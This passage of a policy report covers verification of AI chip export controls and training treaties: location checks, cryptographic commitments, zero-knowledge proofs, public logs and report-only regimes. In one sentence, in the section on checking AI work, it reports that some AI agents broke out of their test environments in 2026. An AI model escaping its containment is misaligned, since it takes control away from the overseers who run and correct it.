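Owners' names can be kept separate from chip numbers if the landmark operator keeps the results, BIS keeps the list of owners, and staff match the two only when a chip fails a check. An intruder would then need to break into both sets of records to link them. This protects small owners better than large ones, because only a few companies could own 100,000 chips that all respond from the same place.

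The regulator could also delete old results, since an export officer mostly needs the latest check. It could delete passing results after 90 days and keep failed ones until it closes the case.

| Reduction | What an investigator could no longer do |
|---|---|
| Record only a pass or failure | See that 2,400 chips had moved together to a warehouse near the border before they vanished |
| Keep names apart from chip numbers | Search all the results for companies that share a director |
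| Delete passes after 90 days | Re-examine last year's passes after learning that a smuggler had faked them |

Inspections need more detail. Avellar points out that inspectors can't confirm that the right chips are in a building without a record of which chips should be there. The owner could keep that record and hand it over before a visit, but might edit it first.

Avellar also describes a check for which BIS would need to know only whom to ask, not where the chips are. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips by courier to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 GPUs, so a few extra removals should not disrupt them much. However, a smuggler might fly a chip back across the border before the deadline, and CSET marked mail-in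 inspections down on security when it compared methods.

### Proving without revealing

A cryptographic commitment would stop an owner from editing the list before an inspection. The owner adds a long random number to the list of chips and their site, computes a fingerprint of the whole, and sends BIS only the fingerprint. BIS cannot work backwards from the fingerprint to the list, and the random number prevents it from finding the list by fingerprinting every likely one and looking for a match. When an inspection is due, the owner reveals the list and the random number, and BIS computes the fingerprint again. If the owner had changed even one serial number, the two fingerprints would not match.

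Thieves who broke into BIS would find only cryptographic fingerprints. But if an owner claimed to have lost the random number, BIS could learn no more from the fingerprints than the thieves could, so the law would have to treat a refusal to open a commitment as a failed check.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a commitment has some property without opening it. For example, a company that has committed to the site of its chips could prove that the site is on a list of ten approved ones without revealing which.

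1. The company shuffles the ten approved sites and makes a new commitment to each.
2. The regulator tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the company opens all ten new commitments, and the regulator checks that they match the approved list.
4. If it lands tails, the company shows that one of the ten contains the same site as its original commitment. Some kinds of commitment allow this while both stay sealed.

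The regulator never sees both answers in the same round, and the company reshuffles every time, so the regulator learns nothing about the site. A company at an unapproved site could prepare for heads or for tails but not for both. It would have a one in two chance of passing each round and about a one in a million chance of passing all 20.

The proof covers what the company recorded, which may not match where the chips are. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (Girish, Gluch et al., 2026) shows how, in theory, to link the record to the actual location. The prover answers timed challenges with encrypted messages and hides its position by sending dummy replies timed to look as though they came from every other permitted place. It can later reveal where it was, for example to give a court an alibi, or prove only that it was in a certain region. One of the paper's examples is a GPU that must stay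 in an American data centre.

Like any location check that relies on ordinary signals, the method can be fooled by several devices working together to imitate one device somewhere else. Preventing this requires quantum messages or hardware that keeps its key secret. Girish and colleagues also assume that the verifiers follow the protocol, so their privacy guarantee does not cover a regulator that violates it to learn more.

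### Checking claims about AI work

Verifying a treaty that limited AI training would require finding out what chips were computing, which companies guard more closely than the chips' locations. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to reveal their secrets. The most detailed plan, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

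Under this plan, a company or state declares its large clusters of chips and what it did with them. The verifier then has to establish four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
- That work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- There are no large hidden clusters.

To protect secrets, the verifier could run its tests on a small separate cluster that both sides guard. The verifier would supply the machines so that it could trust the results, while the other side would control everything that left the room. The cluster would take in the model and its training data and output little more than a pass or fail result. One test would repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to see whether they gave the same results.

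A thousand yes-or-no answers contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a frontier model can take up a terabyte, or eight trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model through the test results. A well-chosen question could still expose a trade secret, so the two sides would have to agree on what the tests may ask. But knowing more about the questions would make it easier for the company to cheat.

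Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four points without the others.

| Layer | What the verifier relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Owners may be able to defeat current features |
| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | The best taps need redesigned networking equipment |
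| Sensors | Power use and other physical signs, plus repeats of declared work | Imprecise, so small violations could go unnoticed |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report a violation | Everyone involved may be loyal |
| Interviews | Staff who give a violation away | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

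The whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems, and they do not estimate how many years that will take. If fixing the chips meant replacing them, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

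*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that serious effort could make rules on AI work in data centres verifiable within a few years. It proposes, among other measures, installing purpose-built verification devices in data centres, which would avoid waiting for a new generation of AI chips. Some testing has begun. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes racks of H100 servers that the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted with monitoring equipment. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including the failures.

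Because so much is kept secret, a verifier who gets a failure cannot look inside to find out why. Human auditors could ask follow-up questions, but every answer would reveal more. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might investigate instead, since the two sides could wipe the agents' memory afterwards. In 2025 the researchers were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough. Agents have since become much more capable, but some broke out of their test environments in 2026, which is a reason to doubt their reliability.

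### Public logs and open designs

Outsiders could also monitor how the holder uses its keys through a public log, like those that exposed Symantec's improper certificates. Listing chips openly would reveal the locations of data centres, but the log could contain cryptographic commitments instead. Only the chip's owner could then read an entry, and the owner could prove its contents to others.

To stop anyone from secretly changing the log, its operator takes a fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one value covers the whole log. Altering an old entry would change that value, and outsiders who had kept a copy would notice. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints, because each round of pairing halves their number. The operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so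 watchers in several countries need to compare the final values they were given.

Firmware is the easiest case because its fingerprints can be public. Apple already publishes a log of software fingerprints for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from iPhones. A phone will send data only to a server that can prove it is running software from that log. A data centre could likewise refuse any Nvidia firmware that was not in a public log. If the US government ordered Nvidia to sign a special version for one country's chips, that version would have to be logged to be accepted, and every customer would see an unexplained release.

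Suppose a thief steals the root key and uses it to certify three fake chips. Verifiers that require a log entry would reject the chips unless the thief logged their certificates. If the thief did log them, Nvidia would find three more certificates in the log than chips it had made.

A licence log would show how many licences the authority had issued, but not which ones it had withheld. Owners would need to log their applications too, so that the authority could not withhold a licence and claim it had never received the application.

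Logs can help detect misuse but do not prevent it. An offline chip would accept a licence signed with a stolen key without checking any log. Its designers could require the log's signature as well, but the log's operator could then stop chips by withholding it, and so would become another dangerous holder. Even when chips are online, someone has to notice the suspicious entry, and by then the firmware may have copied a customer's model. A log would also do little to deter a government that was willing to misuse its power openly.

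Open designs let outsiders look for hidden functions before a chip goes on sale. O'Gara and colleagues would publish only how the governance mechanism works, because the chip's maker may worry that publishing more would lead to copying or help attackers. Publication can attract more testing. One person interviewed by Baker and colleagues knew of a hardware security laboratory that did about 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source systems, partly because they were easier to study. As with FlexHEG, somebody would still have to check that the factory had followed the published design.

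### Leaving out the power to stop chips

A report-only regime has no operating licences. When a chip fails a check, the owner explains why, inspectors visit if the explanation is weak, and the government can then fine or prosecute those responsible or refuse them more chips. Nobody holds a licence key that a thief could steal or a president could use as leverage, and a failure of the regime's servers cannot halt a data centre. Similarly, the IAEA inspects nuclear sites but cannot switch off a reactor, and it refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

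Penalties deter people who have something to lose. Suppose a smuggler would make a $10,000 profit on each of 2,400 chips, or $24 million in total. If each chip sold for $30,000, US law would allow a civil penalty of $144 million, twice the value of the transaction. Smuggling would stop being worthwhile if the chance of paying that penalty exceeded about 17 per cent (24 ÷ 144). But a shell company may have no money to pay it. BIS can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but arresting one means asking another country for extradition. The threat of losing future supplies works better, at least against established cloud companies and server builders.

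O'Gara and colleagues suggest limiting advance monitoring to harms so great that no later penalty would be enough. A few thousand smuggled chips probably do not justify a kill switch by that standard, because they add computing power gradually over several years and the government can still block the next shipment. Location checks backed by inspections and penalties should therefore usually be enough for export controls.

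A report-only regime with pass-or-fail records would leave little to steal from its holder. Someone would still have to decide whether an owner's explanation was good enough, and Nvidia's conflict of interest would matter as much as before. Deleting records could make leniency harder to prove, so Congress would need an outside examiner to review a sample of the explanations before the holder deleted them.

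Training limits are harder to enforce after the event. Suppose a banned training run takes 90 days and monthly checks reveal it by day 30. If inspections and negotiations take another 75 days, the response comes on day 105, 15 days after the model is finished. By then its developer could have copied it anywhere. A treaty would need faster checks or a way to interrupt the run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could demand a temporary pause while it investigated an ambiguous result, but the other government would have to agree.

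Even then, the threat of other parties dropping their own limits might be enough to deter violations without a kill switch. The power to stop chips is easiest to justify when a single violation could cause a catastrophe, because retaliation would come too late.

Baker and colleagues also describe a way for a verifier to see licences without being able to refuse them. The state under inspection would use a small set of its own chips to issue licences to its data centres, and the verifier would monitor all communication with those chips. An undeclared data centre would have to request licences where the verifier could see, or stop working. The state would want spare licensing chips in a secure place, in case someone sabotaged the first set.

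Reducing what a holder knows can conflict with reducing what it can do. Chips that enforced agreed rules themselves, as Dalrymple wanted, would need to send less data. An owner who worried mainly about trade secrets might prefer such chips, while one who worried about a shutdown would rather send reports.

### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some are listed more than once because a simple version is ready before a secure one.

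| Ansari's rating in April 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' billing records, coarse monitoring of power use, physical inspections, export controls, refusing cloud service |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, location checks in software |
| Needs research and development | Secure meters on chips, proof of how someone trained a model, hardware-enforced licences, off-switches |
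| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on chip networking built into the chip |

The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of the published research, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious one. Some ratings may already be out of date. The doubts about zero-knowledge proofs of training rest on a 2023 paper that found them too inefficient at that scale. Since April, Nvidia has begun requiring location checks for its foreign neocloud customers. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected ping-based tracking to take two to four years. Nvidia's requirement came after two, though Fleet Intelligence does not yet protect strongly against a determined owner.

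The mechanisms in the first two rows collect information or restrict access through ordinary rules. The mechanisms that would let someone stop a chip remotely all need more research, so a report-only regime is also the only kind Congress could put into effect soon.

A treaty would have to wait longer. Ansari considers six mechanisms central to verifying one, and only inspections and some controls on chipmaking equipment are ready. The other four are secure meters, proofs of training, FlexHEG and off-switches. Ansari estimates that the most important of these will take six to eight years or more to develop and become widespread, so 2032 at the earliest. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip production and training methods will have spread so far by about then that the countries now leading the industry can no longer insist on these mechanisms.
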